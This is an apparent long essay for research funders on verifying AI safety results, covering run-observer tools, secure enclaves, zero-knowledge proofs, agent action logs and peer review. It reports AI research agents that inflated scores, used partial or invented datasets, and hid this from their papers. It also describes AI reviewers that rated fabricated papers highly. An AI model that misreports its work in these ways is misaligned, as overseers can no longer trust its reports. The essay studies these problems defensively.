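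A calculation by Manifund shows how much depends on that judgement. *When you donate can matter more than where* estimates the return on early donations to Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. About half of the founding team of Resolution, which received the $160 million grant in 2026, seems to have come from Timaeus. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, and divides it by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, for a return of 53 times. Crediting Timaeus with half the grant would give a return of 133 times, and crediting it with 5% would give 13 times. Signed and timestamped records of every payment wouldn't narrow that range. The calculation also treats the grant as a measure of success, although Resolution received the money for research it had yet to do.

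## Proving that an experiment was run

A timestamp preserves whatever the researcher typed, even if it is false. If a probe scored 61% and the researcher logged 97%, the sponsor needs evidence of what the computer actually produced, which the researcher's paper can't provide. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) print two small tables of scores for programs that classify text as positive or negative, and ask readers to pick the one from a real experiment. Both tables are invented, but the scores look plausible, and a language model can write a convincing description of the hardware and settings to go with them.

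A sponsor doesn't have to rely on the researcher's word for a result if something else records the number as the computation produces it. This could be a program that monitors the run or a sealed part of the processor that carries it out. A mathematical proof attached to the result can also show that the computation produced it. These methods differ mainly in whom the sponsor still has to trust, and the ones that require less trust generally cost more.

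### A program that watches the run

Keita and Homan, both at the Rochester Institute of Technology, posted their paper in May 2026 and have since revised it. They want conferences to require "experiment nonrepudiation", meaning that researchers cannot later alter or deny what their computation produced. A system that provides this has to meet six requirements. The program that observes the experiment must not change it or read the dataset. It must tie the reported figures to one run, with signs that the hardware was working. Any later change to the record must be detectable, and anyone must be able to check it without trusting the researcher. The researcher must not hold the key that signs the record.

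The rule about the key is the big difference from the signed logs described earlier, which the researchers sign themselves.

Keita and Homan built a tool called K-Veritas to show that a system can meet these requirements. The researcher types "kveritas run" in front of the command that starts the experiment. K-Veritas launches the experiment, records all its printed output and picks out the scores. It hashes the source files before and after the run, and regularly measures processor, memory and graphics chip use. At the end it combines all of this into one hash and sends only that hash to a server. The server signs the hash and returns the signature without seeing the results, code or data. The researcher gets a signed report, which anyone can check on a public web page, and an archive of the source files.

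Keita and Homan also define the property mathematically. Let *R* be the record that the observer made and *R*\* the record that the researcher hands over. The system must ensure that

P(*R*\* passes the check and *R*\* ≠ *R*) ≤ ε(signature) + ε(hash),

where the two terms on the right are the chances of forging the signature and of finding another record with the same hash. Both are practically zero. This rules out changes to the record after the observer has made it. It doesn't rule out a computer that gives the observer false readings to begin with.

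K-Veritas also registers each run with the server when it ends, even if it failed or somebody interrupted it. The final report gives the number of runs that took place and the number that the researcher kept. These counts may be more useful to a sponsor than the protection against invented figures. Keita and Homan cite a 2009 analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. A basically honest person can easily mislead a sponsor by reporting the best of twenty runs, and a count of runs makes this visible.

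### The record of one training run

The K-Veritas registry includes a reproduction of llama2.c, a small open-source program for training language models. The run trained a Llama 2 model with 15 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a collection of short stories, and took 2 hours 23 minutes on a desktop graphics card on 8 October 2026.

The record shows one run, which the researcher kept, and no failed runs. The final validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in stories it did not train on, was 1.1907. This means the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 30%. The program printed its random seed, the number that determines its random choices, at the start, so the researcher could not have tried several seeds within this run and reported the best one afterwards. None of the 66 source files that K-Veritas tracked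 had changed by the end. The researcher withheld the 50 data files, but the record includes their hashes, so anyone with the same files can confirm that they match.

The hardware readings support the claim that training took place. The graphics chip reached 99% of its capacity, and memory use peaked at 8.46 GB. K-Veritas also checks whether the readings rise and fall together, as they should if they all come from one computation. This run scored 0.50, which the tool classes as coherent, but another run in the registry got the same label with 0.36. Both scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a faked run would score.

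The number of readings also doesn't match the stated rate. Keita and Homan say that the tool takes a reading every second, which would give about 8,580 over the length of the run, but the record has 7,200. Another record has 3,136 readings for a run of just over five minutes, or about ten a second. There is probably an ordinary technical explanation, but a sponsor who relied on the readings would want to know it.

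A third record is closer to what the probe team would produce. It covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds. K-Veritas took eight readings, registered no processor time or memory use at all, and marked the evidence as too thin to judge. Fitting a probe to saved activations can be nearly as quick. The team should therefore run the observer on the longer job as well, when the language model processes the statements and the activations are saved for the first time. (The hash of the activations would then link the two jobs.)

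When Keita and Homan revised their paper, the registry held 43 records in fields from robotics to databases. That is enough to show that K-Veritas works on ordinary experiments, but it is little evidence of how well the tool stands up to people trying to fool it. Keita and Homan also built the tool, so they have an interest in its success.

### Running the test inside a sealed processor

An observer program depends on its computer's operating system, and whoever controls the computer controls the operating system. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, removes that dependence. It is a sealed part of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the operating system cannot read or alter what happens inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that when a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a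 key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. A sponsor can then check remotely which program ran.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves for AI safety tests. The method is meant for cases where a company won't reveal its model and an auditor won't reveal the test questions, because the company could train the model on them.

The procedure has three steps. First, if the model is too big for the enclave, the company has an enclave make a smaller version with less precise numbers and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. For the audit, the company sends the enclave its encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, test code and questions. Later, a member of the public can ask the model a question inside an enclave and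 receive evidence that the answer came from the model that passed the audit.

The probe team could use only the middle step. It would load the language model, the dataset and the probe code. If the probe scored 61%, the signed statement would contain that score. The sponsor could compare the model's hash with that of the version anyone can download, and the code's hash with that of the code published with the paper.

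Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclaves had no GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI models, so everything ran on ordinary processors. The model handled 1.84 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, making the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but according to its table of costs that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Accuracy on the knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% on the GPU, because the model had to be compressed to fit into less memory.

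Most of that overhead came from the lack of a GPU, but Nvidia's newer GPUs have their own enclaves. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that answers took about 21% longer for one model and 27–30% longer for another. A 30% increase in the probe team's $84,000 computing budget would be about $25,000. The team could pay much less by using the enclave only for the runs behind its main results.

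Scale is also becoming less of an obstacle. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggested that enclaves could verify that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result, but described their restriction to a single GPU as the central limitation. By August, the Blackwell benchmark described a system that also encrypts the links between several GPUs. That should be more than enough for the probe grant, though training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

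The sponsor has to trust the chip maker. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that nobody can manipulate the hardware into signing a false description of itself. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. As one precaution, they suggest repeating the audit on chips from different makers, so that a sponsor can choose which chip to trust. This protects better against a false result but makes secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model.

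Who owns the machine also matters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that chip makers have moved towards enclaves with very low overhead, even if that means giving up resistance to physical attack. That tradeoff is reasonable for a team that rents computers from a cloud provider, since the team can't get into the building. A company that runs a safety test in its own data centre can open the machine, so an enclave gives the public less assurance there unless somebody else controls the hardware.

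### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a sponsor check a computation without trusting either the grantee or the chip maker. Running a language model consists of a very long list of multiplications, additions and table lookups. The grantee first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash and prevents the grantee from switching models later. The grantee then runs the model and commits to every intermediate value in the same way. Each step gives an equation that these values must satisfy. For a multiplication, the output minus the product of the two inputs must equal zero.

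Going through the equations one at a time would take as long as the computation itself. Proof systems therefore test a random combination of them. Write the equations as *e*₁ = 0, *e*₂ = 0 and so on up to *e*ₙ = 0. Once the prover has committed to its values, somebody picks a random number *r*, and the verifier tests whether

*e*₁ + *e*₂*r* + *e*₃*r*² + … + *e*ₙ*r*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

If all the equations hold, every term is zero. If any equation fails, the left side is a polynomial that equals zero for at most *n* − 1 values of *r*. With a trillion equations and 2¹²⁴ possible values of *r*, the chance of picking one of those values is less than 1 in 10²⁵. Real systems add steps that let the verifier test the sum without receiving all the values. They can also mask the private values, which makes the proof "zero-knowledge".

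South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A developer can keep its model secret while proving that the model produced each answer to a public set of questions. The developer then bundles these proofs into a certificate that the model achieved the stated score. Before this, the public usually had to trust the scores that developers reported.

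For a long time the proofs took too much computing to be useful for large models. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 388 seconds for a single use of a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a test with 500 questions would take 54 hours to prove. Two faster systems have appeared since. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve at the start of November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, followed later that month with a system for models that anyone can download, and gives these figures for all three, each on one GPU:

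| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion in use for each token | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

FlashProve and Sable were tested on different GPUs and proved different claims. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows each passage, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply. Proving is still far slower than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long for Qwen2.5, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

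Proving a short test has become cheap in money terms, though. If each of the 500 questions and its answer together average 200 tokens, the test totals 100,000 tokens. Sable proves 4,096 tokens for 6.4 cents, so proving the whole test would cost about $1.56 and take 38 minutes. Long evaluations would cost much more. If AI agents working for hours produced a billion tokens, the proofs would cost about $15,600 and keep one GPU busy for almost nine months.

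Song (2026) raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next*. These systems prove results for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the mathematics requires exact arithmetic. AI companies run their models with rounded decimals, and the two versions can give different answers. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token 86.3% of the time. The two other models he examined lost less than two percentage points on standard tests. That may be tolerable for a test score, but the probe team wants to know what happens inside models that people use, and its result would strictly be about the whole-number version.

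Song proposes leaving the model as it is and checking random pieces of the computation, allowing a margin for rounding in each. By the inspector's formula from the site visit, ten random checks catch a cheat 99.9% of the time when half of the computation is bad, yet Song's standard setting uses 315. It needs more because the proof itself, rather than an inspector, determines which pieces to check, so a cheat could keep changing the proof in private until the selection was favourable. If an outsider supplies a random number instead, which a sponsor could easily do, 153 checks are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

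At the standard setting of Song's method, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as substituting a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation.

None of these proofs is good value for the probe grant. The models and the dataset are public, so an inspector can repeat a run for about what it originally cost, while a proof costs dozens of times more. A proof would also need extra work, because the existing systems prove which words a model produced and the team needs a proof about the model's activations. Proofs make more sense for an AI company that reports a safety score for a secret model, because nobody outside can repeat the test. Even then, a proof doesn't show when the test was run, so the company might have run it last year. Song describes the claim as one about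 possessing a valid computation, whichever machine carried it out.

### Proof-of-learning

Training takes much more computing than a test, so researchers looked for a way to show that it had happened without repeating all of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a method in which the trainer saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data used in between. A checker picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and compares the new weights with the saved ones. The same training gives slightly different numbers on another chip, so the weights rarely match exactly and the checker has to allow some difference.

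That allowance was a weakness. Within five months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported that a cheat could pass the check without doing the work it was meant to prove. A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title. The records can still help an honest team show its work, but they aren't a reliable way for a sponsor to catch a dishonest one.

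Recent research has returned to cryptography. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For a 512-token challenge, proving took between 16 and 131 seconds, depending on model size, and committing to the weights took additional time. The probe team doesn't need such a proof, because an inspector can refit its probes.

### Work done by AI agents

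A signed record of a run contains the command that started it but doesn't show whether a researcher or an AI agent decided to run that command. This matters more as agents take over the work between runs, such as writing code, relabelling data and choosing what to try next. Keita and Homan have extended K-Veritas to cover it.

Before the agent starts, the sponsor and the team agree which types of action to record, which might include file changes, tool use, messages and the creation of further agents. The server signs an opening entry that contains this list. A recorder sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to do something on the list, the recorder writes an entry before letting the action go ahead. Hashes chain the entries together, as in the probe team's logs, and the server signs the last entry when the session closes.

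The recorder blocks any action of a listed type until its entry exists. This order is essential because if a team only told the agent to keep a log, a bug or a careless operator could cause it to act without writing anything down.

Keita and Homan claim that such a log guarantees the existence, content and order of actions. Nobody can later deny that an action happened or which agent performed it, substitute different inputs or outputs, or change the sequence. For example, if an agent sees that the probe has scored 61%, relabels forty statements and runs it again to get 74%, the team can't later present the relabelling as a correction made before seeing any results. If several agents work at once, or some create others, the log shows which one did what.

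The guarantee about content covers what the recorder captured at the time. It doesn't mean that the agent would do the same again, since language models often give different answers to the same request. The log also includes only the kinds of action on the list. If the list leaves out reading files, for example, the log can't show whether an agent looked at the test answers before choosing its settings.

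The log helps the sponsor judge who did the work. If the budget pays for two researchers and the log contains 9,000 actions by agents, the sponsor can ask what the researchers did. They may have a good answer, because planning the study and reading the results leave few traces on a computer.

A log of this kind doesn't prove that a particular model chose the actions. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a cryptographic proof for a complete session with a coding assistant. The proof took just under 100 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check. Such a proof could help a sponsor who suspects that a team tested a cheaper model than the one it had promised to test.

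### Objections

Keita and Homan answer the usual complaint that researchers already have too much to do by arguing that adding a prefix to a command is about as much trouble as installing a logging tool. For companies that worry about secrets, they propose a minimal version with only the final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. They seem to be right that adding the prefix takes little effort, but the count of runs may be a greater burden. Exploratory research produces many runs that crash or lead nowhere, and a sponsor who asks for an explanation of each one will lead the team to explore on another computer. The sponsor should say at the start that it expects failures, and ask only about runs that look like serious attempts at the main result.

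A second worry is that if one server signs every record, whoever runs it could end up deciding which science counts, and a thief who stole its key could sign anything. To address this, Keita and Homan want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard and several organisations to provide signatures, and they would let conferences accept papers without a record. They expect it to take three to eight years before conferences could make records compulsory. A single sponsor can avoid most of the problem by running the signing server itself, because it is the party that needs convincing and has little reason to forge evidence for its own use. It could also require records in its next grant agreement without waiting for any conference.

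A person with full control of a machine can deceive a program that runs on it, and Keita and Homan admit that K-Veritas has no defence against this. They reply that K-Veritas still makes cheating harder. Today a researcher can invent a result with a text editor. Under observation, the same researcher would have to tamper with the operating system or run a workload heavy enough to pass for the real experiment, and doing the experiment might be easier. That answer works well for most grants, where the likely culprit is someone under pressure with a deadline coming up, but poorly for a large company with skilled engineers and billions at stake. In that case the sponsor needs hardware that the company doesn't control.

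Runs made outside the observer are harder to deal with. A team can try fifty settings on a private machine and then repeat the best one under observation, and the record will correctly show one run. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs have the same gap, because they provide evidence only about the computation someone chose to submit. As with signed logs, the cloud bill and the plan from the first day help, though the bill covers only computers the sponsor knows about.

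All of these methods would also certify the 97% result from the probe that detects the word "not", since the program really did print that number. Keita and Homan accept that genuine numbers don't make a badly controlled experiment a good one. A badge for verified results might mislead readers into thinking they do.

### Research that leaves no computation

Much AI safety work doesn't involve running experiments on a computer. A philosopher might spend a year on what it means for a machine to be honest, or a lawyer might compare the liability rules of six countries. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant for advice on prediction markets involved no experiment to observe. An observer program could record that somebody had a document open for 400 hours, but this would be intrusive and prove very little.

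Sponsors of such work have to use other evidence. For an interview study, the university can confirm that its ethics committee approved the project, and an inspector can contact a few interviewees who have agreed to be contacted. For a theoretical paper, dated drafts and notes show how the argument developed, and an hour's conversation with the author will usually reveal whether they did the thinking.

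Mathematics is a partial exception. A researcher can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the sponsor can run the check itself. Song's paper comes with 28 files of such proofs. A successful check is excellent evidence that the theorem follows from its assumptions, though it doesn't establish who proved it or when. The sponsor still has to judge whether the theorem describes the real system. Solberg notes that Lean proofs cover FlashProve's protocol, but that the programs that carry it out have had only ordinary testing.

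## Peer review with and without the work record

An observer program can confirm that a probe scored 97%, but a peer reviewer is needed to judge whether the statements used to test it were a fair test. Reviewers advise a conference or journal on whether to accept a paper, and they seldom see the records behind it. Two studies, one of papers by AI systems and one of medical trials, suggest that reviewers would catch many more problems if they saw those records.

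### What a reviewer receives

AI researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS handled its 9,122 submissions in 2021. Researchers submitted their papers without their names on them. Almost every paper got at least three reviewers, who read it, wrote comments and gave it a score. The researchers had a week to reply. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, then led a discussion and recommended a decision. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers. More than 8,000 people served as reviewers, without pay.

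Reviewers score a paper on its quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality is close to soundness, while significance and originality are mostly about whether other researchers will find the paper interesting. None of these scores covers whether the money went on salaries or whether all 200 runs took place. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. A reviewer with a few hours couldn't repeat 200 runs. When papers are anonymous, reviewers also can't ask a university whether the researchers worked there in March.

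A conference also has to pick the papers its audience most wants to see, which can count against a careful study with a disappointing result. If the probes don't work, the team may struggle to publish even though it did everything it promised. NeurIPS has tried to reduce this problem by having authors in 2026 choose a "contribution type" for their paper and having reviewers judge its novelty against that type, which makes room for negative results (Voss, 2026, *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*).

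### Preprints and forum posts

Much AI safety research appears without formal review. Researchers post preprints (papers that no journal or conference has accepted yet) or publish results on their organisation's website or a forum such as LessWrong. Preprint servers screen out obviously unsuitable submissions but don't send papers to referees.

Forum review sometimes works better than conference review, because anyone can comment, including experts who care a lot about the question and can point out an error within hours. But comments are optional, so if a post about probes attracts no objections, the sponsor can't tell whether experts found nothing wrong or never read it. Votes don't help much, since readers can vote for a post because they like its conclusion.

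Even a team that submits to a conference may get its reviews too late for the sponsor. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months from the submission deadline to the decision. If the probe team submitted its paper in the last month of the grant, the sponsor would have to make the final payment without the reviews or delay it until well into the next year.

### How often two committees agree

Beygelzimer and three colleagues ran the 2021 conference and used it to measure how much a decision depends on who the reviewers are. They picked 10% of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. After early rejections and withdrawals, 882 papers remained.

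The committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. To see how bad that is, suppose that both committees had accepted papers by lottery at their actual average rate, *p* = 22.7%. They would then have disagreed on a share

2*p*(1 − *p*) = 35.1%

of the papers. Real reviewers did better than a lottery, but they were closer to it than to perfect agreement. The 23.0% is also slightly flattering, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

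The second committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the first had accepted, and 14.9% of those the first had rejected. Acceptance therefore carries some information, but about half the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process.

An earlier NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, found disagreement on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), so the conference's growth between 2014 and 2021 doesn't seem to have made its decisions much more or less consistent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviewing at another conference, ICLR. Its simulation with three reviewers per paper gives about the same rate of disagreement as the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

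A sponsor who made the last payment depend on acceptance would therefore be paying partly for luck. Awards are even less reliable. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and agreed on only three.

These figures are weaker evidence that reviewers disagree about soundness. NeurIPS had to reject three-quarters of its submissions, so many of the disagreements were probably about which sound papers were interesting enough to accept. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted some of the borderline decisions as agreements, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%.

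The experiment also offers weak evidence about whether reviewers catch serious errors. The organisers accepted any duplicated paper that either committee recommended, unless it had a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers on that ground, so in each of those cases one committee had recommended a paper with a serious error. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal. Nobody searched the other papers systematically for errors, so this doesn't show how often reviewers miss them.

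### More papers, and AI in the review process

Conferences have since become much bigger. *Position* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to over 30,000 in 2025. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Verma adds that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing.

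Some conferences now restrict submissions. ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 and requires anyone who submits three or more papers to review at least six. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that rules like these could turn reviewers into competitors, and simulates groups of authors who secretly agree to praise each other's papers. If a conference randomly assigns a paper *R* reviewers from *N* other researchers, and *m* of those researchers are the author's allies, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is *Rm*/*N*. With four reviewers and ten allies, that is 0.004 in a pool of 10,000 and 0.4 in a pool of 100. In the smaller pool, the chance of getting at least one ally is about 35%.

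Li and colleagues don't measure how common such groups are. But the arithmetic matters for AI safety, where perhaps a hundred people could review a paper on a narrow topic. It applies equally to friends who have no secret agreement.

Reviewers under this pressure miss things. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found more than 50 invented claims that several human reviewers had missed in papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a reference exists. If reviewers miss problems that are this easy to find, sponsors can't assume that they check claims that would take a day to verify.

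Reviewers also use AI to write their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a conference with over 24,000 papers. Some reviewers had to work without language models, and others could use them in limited ways. Which rule applied made almost no difference to scores or final decisions, though reviewers allowed to use the models wrote reviews 5.5–7% longer.

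This doesn't show that AI help is harmless, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted to at least one forbidden use. A sponsor who relies on a conference's reviews can't be sure that a person wrote them.

A sponsor could also use an AI model instead of human reviewers, which is cheap and quick, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Voss reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews, in which the most consistent model gave identical scores across ten repeated reviews for only 56.5% of papers. Requiring identical scores is a strict test that human reviewers would probably fail too. More worryingly, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *BadScientist* that AI reviewers of the time often gave fabricated papers scores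 high enough for acceptance.

Honest attempts with serious faults can also receive high scores. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes research papers. An AI reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from earlier systems. But when Miyai and colleagues examined the output themselves, they found problems with citations and the interpretation of results, as well as invented descriptions that were hard to detect.

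### Checking a paper against its logs

All of these reviewers, human and AI, saw little beyond the manuscript. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the work record helps. They used two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can turn a research task into a finished paper. Both log each step, so an auditor can compare the paper with what happened.

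Luo and colleagues looked for four flaws, all of which could occur in the probe grant:

- **Poor choice of benchmark.** The team tests its probes only on easy statements, such as ones about capital cities.
- **Data leakage.** Some of the statements used to test a probe were also used to fit it, so the score is too high.
- **Misuse of metrics.** The team measures success in whichever way makes the probes look best.
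- **Selection after the fact.** The team tries twenty settings on the final test and reports only the winner.

For each flaw, the study assembled 200 hand-labelled research projects, half with the flaw and half without. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each project as having the flaw or not, using the written rules it was given for recognising that flaw. In one condition it received only the paper, and in the other it also received the logs and the code.

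| Flaw | Flaws detected: paper alone | Flaws detected: with logs and code | False alarms: paper alone | False alarms: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

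With the paper alone, the model's accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It flagged clean projects about as often as flawed ones. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%.

The improvement makes sense for each flaw. A paper that reports the best of twenty settings looks the same as a paper about one setting that worked, and only the log contains the other nineteen. An auditor can detect data leakage by checking in the code which data the program used for fitting.

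Some of the systems' own papers show how much a manuscript can leave out. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems a test in which 20% of the answers were deliberately wrong, so an honest method should have scored no more than about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. It often used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory also created a dataset in one run, to save time according to its log, but the paper didn't disclose the change.

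Even with the full record, the model's flags were too unreliable to act on alone. If one project in ten has a particular flaw, then at the overall rates in the table, only about 22% of the projects the model flagged would have it. A sponsor should treat a flag as a reason to ask the team a question, not as a reason to withhold money. The absence of a flag is more useful, because only about 3% of unflagged projects would have the flaw.

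The experiment probably exaggerates how much logs would help with human research. Some flaws were too rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand and changed the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of those flaws. People also keep less complete logs than AI systems do, and a researcher may reject an idea over lunch without writing it down. None of the four flaws involves inventing a whole study. A team willing to do that could invent the logs too, unless it had to make them tamper-evident as it worked.

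The judge was a mid-2025 model. A current model would probably do better in both conditions, but the experiment doesn't show whether the gap between the conditions would shrink. Some gap would remain, because a reviewer who sees only the paper can't learn about the other nineteen settings if the paper doesn't mention them.

### Patient data in anaesthesia trials

Evidence about human researchers comes from the medical journal *Anaesthesia*. Its editor John Carlisle was worried about false data and began to check every randomised trial submitted to the journal. For some trials he also asked for the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. The typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells, whereas a manuscript usually gives averages for about five characteristics, such as age and weight, in each group of patients. Carlisle looked for repeated sequences of numbers,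 impossible values and patients who appeared twice.

Carlisle (2020), *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted from February 2017 to March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets of individual patient data (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without them (2%). He called 43 of the 526 trials "zombies" because he thought their data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted the paper if it had found out after publication.

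The comparison between 44% and 2% is misleading on its own. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when he already suspected a trial, so false data would have been more common in that group even if the spreadsheets had not helped him detect it. From 2019, the journal asked for data routinely, but mainly from the countries that submitted the most trials, and trials from those countries may have contained false data more often than others.

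A fairer test compares all the trials before and after the change, whether or not their authors sent data. The journal obtained spreadsheets for 5% of trials before the change and 65% after. The share of trials in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Fraud is unlikely to have become seven times as common in a year, so most of the increase must have come from looking at the data. Some may have come from Carlisle's growing experience. He also made the judgements himself, knowing which trials had spreadsheets.

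Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, studied 209 of the later trials. All 35 that the journal had put in the worst category were among those with patient data. The study relied on the journal's original investigations, so it doesn't independently confirm Carlisle's judgements. Bramley and colleagues also looked for features of the manuscripts that would have identified the bad trials, such as the size of the study or the way it reported its statistics, but found none that did so reliably.

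An expert who has the data can still miss a problem. Carlisle missed repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the fourth revision of the paper, when the authors explained that a medical student had made up the numbers for them. The same could easily happen with 200 log files, so a reviewer should search them with software as well as read them.

The journal later asked for patient data from everyone whose trial went to peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that authors provided data for 59 of 68 trials (87%), although most of the manuscripts didn't mention that data were available. After the request, researchers from six trials reported mistakes of their own that they wanted to correct, and one group withdrew its paper without sending any data. A sponsor could get some of this benefit with a single email telling the probe team that somebody will look at the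 logs before the final payment.

### Running the code again

Computer scientists check the work behind a paper through artifact evaluation, in which volunteers try to run the paper's code and data (the artifact). USENIX Security, a large computer security conference, awards one badge if the materials are public, another if they run and a third if they reproduce the paper's results. The volunteers generally evaluate the artifact after the conference has accepted the paper, so a failure doesn't affect acceptance.

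For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues spent about eight person-years trying to reproduce the results of 744 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences. They found code for 298 of them (40%). About 44% of those artifacts ran, and 59 gave results within 5% of the published ones, which is 20% of the artifacts and 8% of all 744 papers.

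These numbers are bad, but most of the failures were due to poor packaging. Olszewski and colleagues allowed an hour to get each artifact working and ten hours to train a model. Some authors had left the instructions blank. One paper reported a gain in performance, but its code only printed "DONE!". Of the 70 artifacts whose results could be compared with the paper's, 84% matched and only 11 contradicted it. Authors with solid results may take more trouble over their code, so the other papers' results might have matched less often.

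Artifact committees have had less effect than one might hope. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in published code after USENIX introduced its committee in 2020. Artifacts that the committee evaluated ran more often, but authors volunteer for evaluation, and those who do probably have tidier code to begin with.

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same group, covered 2,009 papers. Only 3.9% came with code that reproduced the results. One of the two conferences with an artifact committee did no better than the two without. At the other, ACSAC, authors submitted over 90% of their artifacts to the committee, and about 40% of the artifacts ran.

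A sponsor can do better than a conference here because it can still withhold money. It could ask the probe team to package its code so that one command refits the probes and prints the paper's main table, then pay an outsider to run that command on a clean computer. At $150 an hour, a one-hour attempt costs 0.05% of a $300,000 grant. The sponsor should tell the team about this on the first day, since code is much easier to package while the people who wrote it still remember how it works.

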